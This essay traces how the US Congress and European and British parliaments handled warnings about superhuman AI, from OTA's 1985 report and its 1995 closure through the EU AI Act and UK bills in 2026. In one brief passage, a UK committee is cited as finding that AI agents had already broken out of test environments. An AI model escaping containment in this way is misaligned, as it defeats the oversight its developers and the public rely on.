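OTA seems never to have assessed AI beyond the human level. The closest it came was a 20-page section of the 300-plus-page report *Information Technology R&D* (1985). Two House committees and a subcommittee requested the report because they were worried about foreign competition, especially from Japan, and about how the break-up of the telephone company AT&T would affect research, but they did not ask whether the technology might become dangerous. According to the report's opening chapter, the main issue was whether federal policies were adequate for advancing information technology.

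The section on AI in the chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development* drew on a workshop that OTA held with leading researchers in October 1983, and gave Congress a sober account of what AI could do. The most promising products were expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement by following "if-then" rules. Engineers built them by interviewing specialists at length and writing down the rules the specialists used, including some they had never put into words. The programs could rival an expert on a narrow task, but had no common sense and in practice could handle fewer than 2,000 rules.

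OTA's analysts explained that it was hard to go further because, as a program stores more facts, the number of possible paths to a given piece of information grows exponentially, and even the fastest computers bog down. They used the word "speculative" for machines that could adapt to situations their designers had not anticipated. They also reminded readers that the computing pioneers John von Neumann and Alan Turing had expected machines to equal or surpass human intellect soon, and that later waves of optimism had ended in disappointment.

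So OTA knew of the idea that machines might surpass people. Its only long-range forecast was that computers would behave in ways "we would now call 'intelligent'" at some time in the next century, which it said few computer scientists doubted. The forecast was right, but it covered a hundred years and gave legislators no reason to act at any particular time.

The analysts saw that the stakes could be high. They mentioned "profound questions" about employment and about AI's potential to "enhance or compete with human intellect". They worried that people might come to rely on automated systems that could fail, and asked whether scientists should consider the public interest when deciding what to research. But they raised these questions in a few sentences without trying to answer them. They gave no scenarios like those in the climate study, and no options for dealing with machines that could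 outthink people.

OTA was better on the near term. The Pentagon's research agency was about to spend $600 million over five years on military AI, including unmanned vehicles and assistants for pilots. OTA warned that this programme depended on scientific breakthroughs that nobody could schedule, and that funders might abruptly withdraw if AI failed to meet high expectations. Enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed a few years later, in what researchers call an "AI winter".

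OTA did not foresee how machines would become much more capable. It mostly treated knowledge as something engineers had to write down, and gave machine learning one short paragraph. Modern systems instead learn from enormous amounts of data. Few experts in 1983 expected this, so OTA deserves little blame, but its method tended to reproduce what leading specialists already believed. A panel of people with opposing interests is good at checking bias but much less likely to catch an assumption its members all share.

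Even so, the report contained some of the material for a longer-range study. It described a robot cart at Stanford that travelled three to five metres an hour with a computer that ran a million instructions a second. It estimated that the human retina alone performs at least 10 billion operations a second, and it predicted that microchips would keep improving rapidly into the 1990s and probably beyond. OTA could have used such figures to estimate when computers would be fast enough to match parts of the brain. That estimate would have given Congress a date to revisit the question, though it would not have shown when anyone would know how to program such computers.

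The policy issues OTA set out for Congress were telecommunications deregulation, training, universities, foreign programmes and science policy. OTA gave no advice on superhuman AI, so Congress cannot have ignored any. The House Committee on Science and Technology was one of the committees that had requested the report. Under a later name, it heard Sherman's question in 2003. Its chair could have asked OTA to study superhuman AI at any time before the office closed, but nothing suggests that any chair did.

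## Why did Congress close the office in 1995, and what has done its work since?

In 1993, when Democrats still controlled both chambers, a handful of conservative Republicans tried and failed to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The election of November 1994 gave Republicans the Senate and, for the first time in four decades, the House. They had promised in their platform, the Contract with America, to cut Congress's spending on itself, including a third of House committee staff. OTA was by far the smallest of the agencies that advised Congress. It took up about one percent of Congress's own budget, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

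### How the two chambers decided

Ron Packard, a California Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that wrote the annual bill that funds Congress. His bill for fiscal year 1996 eliminated OTA, which he called "legislative rightsizing". He praised its "invaluable service" and "good, solid professionals" but said other agencies did the same things. The House Appropriations Committee wanted the Congressional Research Service or the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to take over any functions worth keeping. It also suggested turning to the National Academy of Sciences, universities and private institutions.

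Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save most of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service. Henry Hyde, a conservative from Illinois, backed him, saying the plan would reduce OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and eliminate 50 of its 190 jobs while preserving its function. The Congressional Research Service writes in its history of OTA that Houghton's amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate Appropriations Committee report that describes the House as having adopted it. The senators then rejected the transfer, because they thought the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would "substantially harm" the research service.

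Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, argued on the Senate floor that nobody else could do the office's work. He said GAO employed "auditors and accountants, not scientists", and the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' questions. He also expected Congress to cut these agencies' budgets or give them more to do.

President Clinton vetoed the bill because Congress was funding itself before it had funded the rest of the government, not because of OTA. Congress passed the same text again and it became law. OTA closed on 29 September 1995, with $3.6 million to wind up its affairs. Congress gave instructions for disposing of OTA's computers and library but left the 1972 statute in place. House leaders had not formally appointed anyone to OTA's board that year, so only its senators remained to oversee the closure.

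### What the critics said

The complaint about duplication was older than the Republican majority. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat who ran the Senate's equivalent of Packard's subcommittee, said that colleagues often told him OTA repeated other agencies' studies. The colleagues seem to have been mostly wrong, since Congress would not have needed to order a pilot project in technology assessment from GAO in 2001 if GAO had already been doing the same work.

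Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican and former chairman of the House Science Committee, objected mainly to OTA's slowness. Its reports usually took 18 months to two years. He cited an energy report that arrived about six months after Congress had passed a major energy bill (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). Walker said the report contained some better options than the law did.

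Walker had a fair point about bills that were already moving, but speed matters much less for distant risks. A five-year study of superhuman AI that began in 2003 would have come out two decades before the earliest date the witnesses gave Sherman. Julie Gorte, a former OTA analyst, told The New Atlantis that the office worked on "termites in the basement" problems rather than "wolf at the door" ones. The National Academies were no quicker. Peter Blair, who ran one of their divisions, told the House Science Committee in 2006 that an average study took 18 months, often after six to nine months of contracting.

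The accusation of bias mattered more to OTA's closure than the floor speeches suggest. According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans thought OTA was too liberal to keep funding, but rarely said so in public. They remembered its criticism of Reagan's missile defence plans, and the 1977 row in which a Republican quit the board, complaining that Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". John Gibbons, OTA's longtime director, left in 1993 to become Clinton's science adviser and took several senior staff with him. Some former employees estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the office's staff were Democrats. None of this proves that the reports were slanted, and half of the board that approved each study was Republican, but staff who mostly share a political outlook can easily overlook the same objections.

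Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House in 1995, was still defending the closure in 2019. In an email to Cahlink, he called OTA a "staff driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal democrats" that gave Congress "inadequate and often bad advice". He argued that members could get advice directly from scientists, since any member could contact any Nobel Prize winner in the country. His spokesman had asked in 2004 why anyone would put "a filter" between a member and a scientist.

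The Science Committee's later debates about AI are a good test of this argument, because its members did hear directly from scientists. By the 2005 vote on Sherman's study, each side was quoting the experts it preferred. Gingrich was right that Congress could easily find scientists to talk to, but it had nobody with the time to work out why they seemed to disagree.

### What the defenders said

Many of OTA's defenders thought Republicans had abolished the whole agency to show they were serious about cuts, since the savings hardly mattered in a federal budget of $1.5 trillion. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican who had spoken against OTA on the House floor, could not remember exactly why he had done so when Cahlink asked him in 2019. He said he had been "rather dimwitted on science" at the time. Jerry Taylor, who had worked at the libertarian Cato Institute on plans to dismantle agencies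 like OTA, said conservatives were "out gunning for it" because its experts disagreed with some of their "dodgy ideas".

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who published a book about OTA in 1996, blamed the closure on the office's neutrality. OTA had survived by refusing to take sides, which made it acceptable to both parties but left neither with much to lose if it closed. An agency that regularly supplied one party with arguments would have had committed defenders, though it would also have had opponents in power whenever the other party won.

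Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argues in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because "too few members ever used it". She borrows a test from research on scientific advice, under which advice affects decisions only if it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the user needs at that moment. In her view, OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never became salient.

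Goldman is right about ordinary members but not about committees. Committee chairs kept OTA busy, and in surveys most congressional staff called its work useful. But a junior member could not order a study, and the large class of new Republicans elected in 1994 barely knew the office existed. The same election removed every Democratic chair in the House, so OTA lost most of the people there who regularly requested its studies, just when it needed their support.

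Still, OTA had more support than either Bimber or Goldman implies. If the Senate committee described the House vote correctly, a majority of Gingrich's chamber wanted to keep most of OTA's analysts working inside another agency. The plan failed because senators wanted to protect the Congressional Research Service.

The most likely explanation combines several of these. Republicans had promised to cut Congress's budget and needed something to cut. OTA was small, many of them distrusted it, and few of the members voting had ever used it. Supporters of the closure cited duplication mostly because it was a respectable reason to give in public.

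### What Congress had left

Inouye was right about the other agencies. In 1999 the Congressional Research Service moved many of its science analysts into units covering energy, health, defence and other subjects. Blair thought this greatly diluted its coverage of science policy, while the service's managers thought it improved the analysis. The service's staff mostly answered questions within hours, days or weeks. Congress asked the National Academies for 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, up from the usual 22 or so, but the number was back to normal by 2001 and 2002.

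Congress also had fewer people to read the advice it received. The National Academy of Public Administration found, in a 2019 study that Congress had ordered, that committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings fell by 63 percent over roughly the same period. The academy also found that the research service and GAO had shrunk, and that members' own offices spent more of their time answering constituents. Some of the decline in committee staff came before 1995, so the Republican cuts cannot explain all of it. Even so, Congress would have had less time for a new report on a distant danger than it had when OTA was open.

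GAO, which changed its name to the Government Accountability Office in 2004, came closest to replacing OTA. In 2001 Congress let it spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and GAO chose to study the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. Reports on cybersecurity and wildfires followed in 2004 and 2005. It then published no technology assessments for five years. By the end of 2019 it had produced 16, a total that OTA often exceeded in a single year.

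GAO had little experience of policy analysis, and outside reviewers found its first assessment only minimally useful to Congress, according to The New Atlantis. Climate engineering, which GAO assessed in 2011, was the early subject best suited to a long-range study. GAO's first assessment of AI came out in March 2018, almost 15 years after Sherman's question, and covered near-term uses such as automated vehicles and criminal justice. The second, in December 2019, covered machine learning in drug development.

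In January 2019 GAO set up a larger science office, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It started with 49 people and had more than 100 by June 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Its recent subjects include generative AI and the technology's effects on people and the environment. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace OTA. The team is now more than half the size OTA was, though it also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating costs.

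Nobody had clearly taken over OTA's original task of early warning. The National Academy of Public Administration found that no agency expressly claimed responsibility for regular "horizon scanning" for Congress, which means producing short reports on technologies that might matter in future and roughly when. GAO had done some similar work. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the research service, and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser to scan the horizon and help committees hire experts.

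### Why OTA has not come back

The 1972 law still stands, so Congress could restart OTA just by funding it. Congress revived the Administrative Conference of the United States, which also closed in 1995, with an appropriation of $1.5 million in 2009. Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist, led most of the early attempts to restore OTA's funding, and Mark Takano, a California Democrat, led most of the later ones.

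| Year | Proposal | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Holt's bills to reopen OTA | $20 million a year for six years | The House Science Committee took no action |
| 2004 | Holt's plan for an assessment centre inside GAO | $30 million | The House rejected it |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Senator Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican | $25 million a year for six years | A Senate committee took no action |
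| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments to restart OTA | $2.5 million, from a fund for historic House buildings | The House rejected both |
| 2016 to 2018 | Takano's three amendments to restart OTA | $2.5 million in 2016 and 2017, from the budget for maintaining the Capitol | The House rejected all three, the first by 179 to 223 |
| 2019 | The House's own funding bill | $6 million | The final law left the money out |

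Holt also asked for $2.5 million in 2010 and expected the budget to grow to about $35 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010). Dozens of scientific, environmental and labour groups supported him.

Republican opposition explains many of the failures to reopen OTA. Almost all of the 87 members who co-sponsored Holt's 2001 bill were Democrats. The New Atlantis attributed Republican resistance to cost, reluctance to admit a mistake and, above all, the belief that OTA had been biased. But Democrats did not reopen the office when they held both chambers from 2007 to 2010 and in 2021 and 2022. In 2007 the Senate Appropriations Committee rejected a separate office "owing to budget constraints", and Congress instead gave GAO $2.5 million for technology assessments.

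GAO's work made it easier to put off a decision about OTA. In 2019 Jaime Herrera Beutler, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee, wanted to wait for the National Academy of Public Administration's study before deciding whether to revive OTA. The study came out that October, but its panel had not evaluated a revival, because Congress seemed to have chosen GAO for the job. The panel also took Congress's inaction as a guide to what was possible. Michael McCord, a panel member, told Congress that one "can't help but notice" that it had declined to revive the office for 25 years.

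Spending money on Congress itself also wins politicians few votes. Kosar told Transformer that voters often assume Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Holt and Takano tried to avoid that problem by asking for small sums and taking the money from building maintenance, but members then had to choose between funding OTA and maintaining their own workplace.

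Later bills tried to fix OTA's faults as well as revive it. In September 2019, Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. The bills would have let any member request an assessment and let staff give quick briefings without the board's review. These changes would have answered the complaint about slowness and given junior members a reason to care about the office. Neither bill got out of committee. Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act* (2022) reports that Takano and three other Democrats tried again in February 2022. That bill did not advance either.

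### The proposals of 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced H.R. 10946 with three Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act. "Congress cannot continue flying blind into the future," Takano said (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026). The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and report on scientific trends "of national importance" (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). It could borrow scientists from universities and companies for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and the research service to avoid repeating their work.

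The bill specifies no funding. Will gives the latest request as $6 million, while Zach Graves, who co-wrote a 2018 proposal to revive OTA, thinks an equivalent office would now cost nearly $100 million a year. Takano introduced the bill with about two months left in the congressional term, so it will almost certainly die in January 2027 and have to be reintroduced under the Democratic majority.

The two-week deadline could also leave less time for studying slow risks. Committee requests had already pulled OTA away from early warning in the 1970s, and a small staff legally required to answer every question within two weeks may never get to long-term risks. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the Federation of American Scientists expects the office to manage both quick answers and deeper studies of long-term issues. That seems possible at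 $100 million a year but much less likely at $6 million.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study biotechnology and defence, has drafted two alternatives and is looking for members to introduce them. The first, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would write GAO's science office into law for ten years, at $13.4 million a year. Its staff would have to look for emerging developments and report them to members. At the start of each Congress, they would also send members a list of subjects the office could analyse. Members could then learn of dangers they had not already thought of, and with ten years of guaranteed money, the office's survival would not be in question every year.

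The second draft, the commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create the science adviser's office that the National Academy of Public Administration had recommended. The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from the research service and three from GAO's science office. Any member could ask the adviser for an assessment, and the office would hold monthly briefings and help committees recruit experts. Of all the 2026 proposals, this one does the most to address the shortage of people in Congress who can use advice. However, the briefings would include contributions from technology industry leaders, who already have plenty of access.

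### Did the closure delay action on AI?

OTA had been gone for about seven and a half years when Sherman questioned the witnesses in April 2003. Everything Congress did about the warning afterwards, it did without OTA, but that does not mean OTA's absence caused the delay. No committee had asked OTA to study superhuman AI in the more than two decades it existed. GAO had begun doing technology assessments by 2002, but it published nothing on AI until 2018. When the Science Committee rejected Sherman's study in 2005, nobody complained that there was no agency to carry it out.

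The best argument that the closure mattered concerns Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican who chaired that committee. He supported bills to bring OTA back. He had also agreed to Sherman's study in 2004, then backed out when others objected to putting it in the bill. If OTA had still been open, Boehlert could have asked its board for a study by letter, without changing the bill. Such a letter would have been easy to send, and he might have sent it to keep his promise.

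Congress might then have had a serious study of advanced AI by about 2007. A binding rule would still have been unlikely, because OTA's climate report had not produced one, though its warning had far more scientific support than Sherman's.

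## Did parliaments that kept such offices act sooner on AI?

Several European parliaments set up technology assessment offices in the late 1980s, partly modeled on OTA, and most kept them after Congress closed its own. If losing OTA delayed American action on AI, these parliaments should have noticed the warning sooner than Congress or done more about it.

This is only a rough test, because there are few cases and they differ in more than their offices. British governments, for instance, face fewer obstacles to passing a law than party leaders in Congress do. Most leading AI companies are American, so members of Congress have more jobs and investment to lose by regulating them. The cases also influenced one another. Germany and Denmark get most of their AI law from the European Union, and British MPs writing about AI in 2016 cited a draft that a European Parliament committee was then considering.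 The European offices are also all much smaller than OTA was, so even if they did poorly, OTA might still have done better.

| Legislature | Advisory office | First major report on AI | First treatment of loss of human control | First binding rule for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OTA until 1995, then a smaller effort at the congressional auditor | 1985, as one section of an OTA report | 2003, in a hearing and a clause about AI surpassing people | No federal rule |
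| European Union | Technology assessment panel since 1987 | 2017 | 2016, in a draft that members later cut | AI Act, with duties from August 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Parliamentary office since 1989 | 2016 | 2016, briefly, in the same report | None |
| Germany | Parliamentary office since 1990 | 2020 | Not among the six themes of the 2020 inquiry | The EU's AI Act |
| Denmark | Board of Technology, state-funded until 2011 | No large inquiry | No large inquiry | The EU's AI Act |

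Congress heard about superhuman AI and wrote it into a law more than a decade before the European institutions took up the subject, even though OTA had already closed. So the offices did not get the warning to parliaments sooner, and any advantage they gave must lie in what parliaments did after hearing it.

### A European warning, and how members cut it

On the European Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), members commission studies and a small staff manages them. The Parliament cannot propose laws itself and can only ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so.

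In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, was preparing such a request for the Legal Affairs Committee. Her proposal, dated 31 May, was the European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). Much like Brad Sherman in the House Science Committee, she warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare, they might lose control of it and perhaps not survive.

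Amendments published by the European Parliament show that the committee's members then proposed changes to the warning. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Matthijs van Miltenburg and Kaja Kallas (later Estonia's prime minister), wanted to delete it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the reference to a few decades but removed everything about control and survival. Delvaux kept the danger but replaced her own time frame with "in a long-term perspective". Only Angel Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian conservative, called for action in the meantime, by adding that the danger would arise if people did not monitor AI closely.

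The committee ended up with the weaker wording in each compromise. By January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) mentioned only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". The sentence no longer gave a date or a reason for concern. The full Parliament adopted it unchanged in February.

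Some useful requests survived in the European Parliament's final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Members called it essential that humans control intelligent machines "at all times", asked for research into possible long-term risks, and told the Commission to consider creating a European agency for robotics and AI. But they also wanted a "gradualist, pragmatic and cautious approach", starting with civil liability, meaning who pays when a robot hurts someone.

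STOA contributed to the nearer-term part of this work. The resolution cites STOA's study of the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", such as robots and driverless cars, and credits its staff with helping to draft a charter on robotics. The charter contained a code of conduct for engineers, another for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. STOA provided real expertise, but nothing suggests that it tried to save the paragraph about losing control.

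### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

Delvaux's report is only loosely connected to the EU's AI Act of 2024. Members had asked for a directive on civil liability, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Commission did not propose one for AI until 2022, and in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The AI Act instead sets conditions for selling and using AI. According to Parltrack, a site that follows European legislation, the Parliament's next big statement on the subject after Delvaux's report was about industrial policy and passed in February 2019 by 572 votes to 54.

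The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and nearly left out the technology Delvaux had worried about in her draft. Its proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, while a spam filter did not. A model that can write, program and give advice has no single purpose, so it did not fit the scheme, and the proposal had no rules for it.

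National governments, which share lawmaking with the Parliament through the EU Council, began discussing general-purpose AI later in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. The Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had young AI companies they hoped would compete with American ones. The negotiators kept binding rules in the deal they reached in December, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

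Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The act's preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control, a danger that members had cut from a non-binding resolution in 2017, among the risks developers should assess.

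The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Pressure for delay mainly concerned other parts of the act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases from August 2026 until December 2027, but not the rules for general-purpose models.

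Europe therefore took a little over nine years to get from Delvaux's draft to binding duties, while Congress had passed no such law 23 years after Sherman's question. But counting from the first warning makes a legislature that heard it late look faster. Europe's count starts in the spring of 2016, when a computer had just beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go and machine learning was already a large business. Counting from 2016 for both is fairer and still puts the EU ahead, but by much less.

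ChatGPT probably did more than STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment office, to bring general-purpose AI models into the EU's AI Act. ChatGPT was not the only cause, because the Council had started work on these models before it came out. Still, STOA had existed for more than 30 years when the Commission proposed the act without any rules for them.

### Britain: ten years of reports and no law

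The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) mostly writes short briefings for members of both houses. Select committees have done most of Parliament's work on very capable AI.

The Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry in 2016 after ministers failed to produce even a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. *Oral evidence* (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, 2016) lists a joint written submission from four organisations concerned with risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the institute, also appeared in person. The MPs therefore heard about distant risks directly from specialists, without needing POST to find them.

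That October, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) repeated a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". It also described work at Google DeepMind on a way to interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid being interrupted. But the MPs thought some larger effects might be decades away and that it was "too soon" to set rules for the whole field. Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

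Their main recommendation, a standing commission on AI, suited a slow risk quite well because it could have watched for signs that it was time for rules. Its members would come from law, philosophy, the social sciences and computing, and it would advise on any regulation needed to limit AI's "progression". The four organisations had suggested something similar, modelled on Mary Warnock's inquiry into in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. The government did not set up a commission in that form, though in 2018 it created a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers.

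Two reports from the House of Lords were more dismissive. In 2018 the Lords AI committee concentrated on existing uses of AI and considered a general AI law inappropriate at that stage. In February 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out, the Lords communications committee judged AI highly unlikely to threaten humanity's existence within the next decade. It worried that the government was paying too much attention to such dangers and too little to AI's opportunities.

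When the Lords debated the 2024 report, one peer pointed out that seven of its 259 paragraphs dealt with existential risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The committee had written that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline", and the peer was unhappy with relying on hope. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Clement-Jones told the Lords that he was "increasingly alarmed" and that nobody had a method for controlling systems smarter than people.

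By September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, had proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful AI that risked widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control" (quoted in Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, 2026). The committee did little to publicise the proposal. Its press summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), gives manipulation and the misuse of personal data as examples of what the law should prohibit, but leaves out superintelligence. Most of the summary of its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is about harms such as discrimination and sexual deepfakes.

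Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence a few days before the report came out. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to UnHerd (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help.

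A second committee set out what a less drastic law might contain. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed ten gaps. The government could not require access to a model before release, make companies report incidents, or stop them from deploying a dangerous system. The MPs did not consider loss of control a distant possibility, because AI agents had already broken out of test environments.

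Ministers promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024 but had still not introduced one. In October 2026 the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline for replying to the human rights committee passed in November without any commitments.

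On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He read out a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that nobody knew how far this would go (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The government plans to seek an international agreement through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before it introduces a dedicated law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). There is a decent case for that order, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But Britain could, like the EU, require safety tests for models sold in its market without waiting for anyone else.

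Britain is the clearest counterexample to the idea that Congress was slow because it lacked expert advice. Parliament kept its office, POST, MPs heard from specialists in 2016, and in 2023 the government founded the AI Security Institute, which the business committee calls an internationally recognised centre of expertise. Ten years after the first report, Britain still has no AI law. POST does not advise ministers, who control most of Parliament's timetable, so its record is weak evidence of what a better parliamentary office could achieve, but ministers had plenty of expertise of their own by 2026.

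### Germany and Denmark

Germany and Denmark are a useful comparison because Germany kept its office while Denmark stopped funding its own. The German parliament, the Bundestag, has had an Office of Technology Assessment since 1990, run by a research institute in Karlsruhe. Denmark's Board of Technology dated from 1986 and became known for consensus conferences, at which ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote their own conclusions. Congress suggested the format in its 2003 nanotechnology law. In late 2011 the Danish government decided to end the board's state funding, and the board became an independent foundation the following year.

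The Bundestag created an inquiry commission on AI in June 2018, with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. This was a much larger effort than any Congress had made by then. The commission divided its work among groups on the economy, the state, health, work and education, transport, and the media. None of them dealt with losing control of advanced AI. The commission delivered a report of about 800 pages in October 2020. Earlier that year, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks it had not been specifically trained for.

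The German office could respond quickly to a new technology. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, it published a study for the Bundestag on this kind of model. Slowness had been one of the main complaints about OTA. But seven months after the study, the German government opposed binding rules for the same kind of model. Ministers, rather than the Bundestag, negotiate EU laws with other governments.

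Denmark had no comparable state-funded office by then, and the same European rules took effect there on the same day. In the spring of 2025, its parliament passed a law naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, before Germany did. That was an administrative task, so it is weak evidence of foresight. Comparing the two countries shows no sign that losing an office seriously slowed a country's response to AI, but any effect would be hard to see because EU institutions made the important decisions.

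### Did the offices dismiss the danger themselves?

STOA did consider whether people should fear AI. In October 2017 it held a workshop with speakers from sociology, policy, computer science and philosophy, described in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017). It then published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), four essays that gave members who read them a fair sample of the disagreement. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, took the danger from superintelligence seriously, while Peter Bentley, a British computer scientist, thought such fears misplaced.

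The office's own framing was less balanced. *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018), which announced the essays, led with an endorsement that called many hopes and fears about AI "barely grounded in reality". The briefing *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019) contrasted existing tools for diagnosing cancer with self-replicating robots that might have extreme effects "centuries from now", and called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". The office's project entry, EPTA's *Why artificial intelligence matters*, likewise describes the longer-term challenges as depending on developments "that may never happen".

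The briefing reasonably separated existing tools from speculation, and the robots are still speculative. But they did not represent the danger in Delvaux's draft well, because the draft warned about intelligence and put that danger only decades away. A member who read the briefing in 2019 would have had little reason to ask how the Commission's coming proposal would handle a single model that could perform many different tasks.

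Experts still disagree about the danger, so the offices were not ignoring a settled finding. The House of Lords Library reports disagreement over when, "if ever", active loss of control will become a significant risk. Like OTA in 1985, STOA mostly reflected the prevailing expert view, which before ChatGPT was that superhuman AI looked remote.

This comparison weakens the claim that Congress was slow because it lost OTA. Britain had an office and plenty of expertise but passed no AI law. Denmark lost its office and got the same law as Germany, which kept its office. The EU went furthest, but its office played down the distant risk, and the crucial rules came after a product had made the technology hard to ignore.

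Such offices can help legislators who have already decided to look at a subject, as STOA's help with the robotics charter and the German office's quick study of ChatGPT show. If OTA had survived, it might have helped Congress write a better AI bill, but the record of its European counterparts gives little reason to think that Congress would have wanted one sooner.

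## Why do informed legislators still put off slow risks?

British ministers had plenty of expertise on AI and still passed no law, so something besides ignorance must hold legislators back. Political scientists usually blame voters, short terms in office, scarce attention or organised interests. They have tested these explanations mostly on natural disasters, pensions and climate change, where costs and benefits are easier to measure than they are for a technology nobody has built yet.

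### Voters

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the common complaint that voters reward politicians for cleaning up after a disaster but not for preparing for one. For nearly every US county, they compared the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending there over the previous three years. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. They allowed for national swings and compared each county with itself at other elections, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

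Healy and Malhotra's "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" found that the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person. They estimated that $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. They detected no gain in votes from preparedness spending, even though each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The $15 is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and they accept that the next project on the list would probably save less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent almost 16 times as much on relief as on preparedness.

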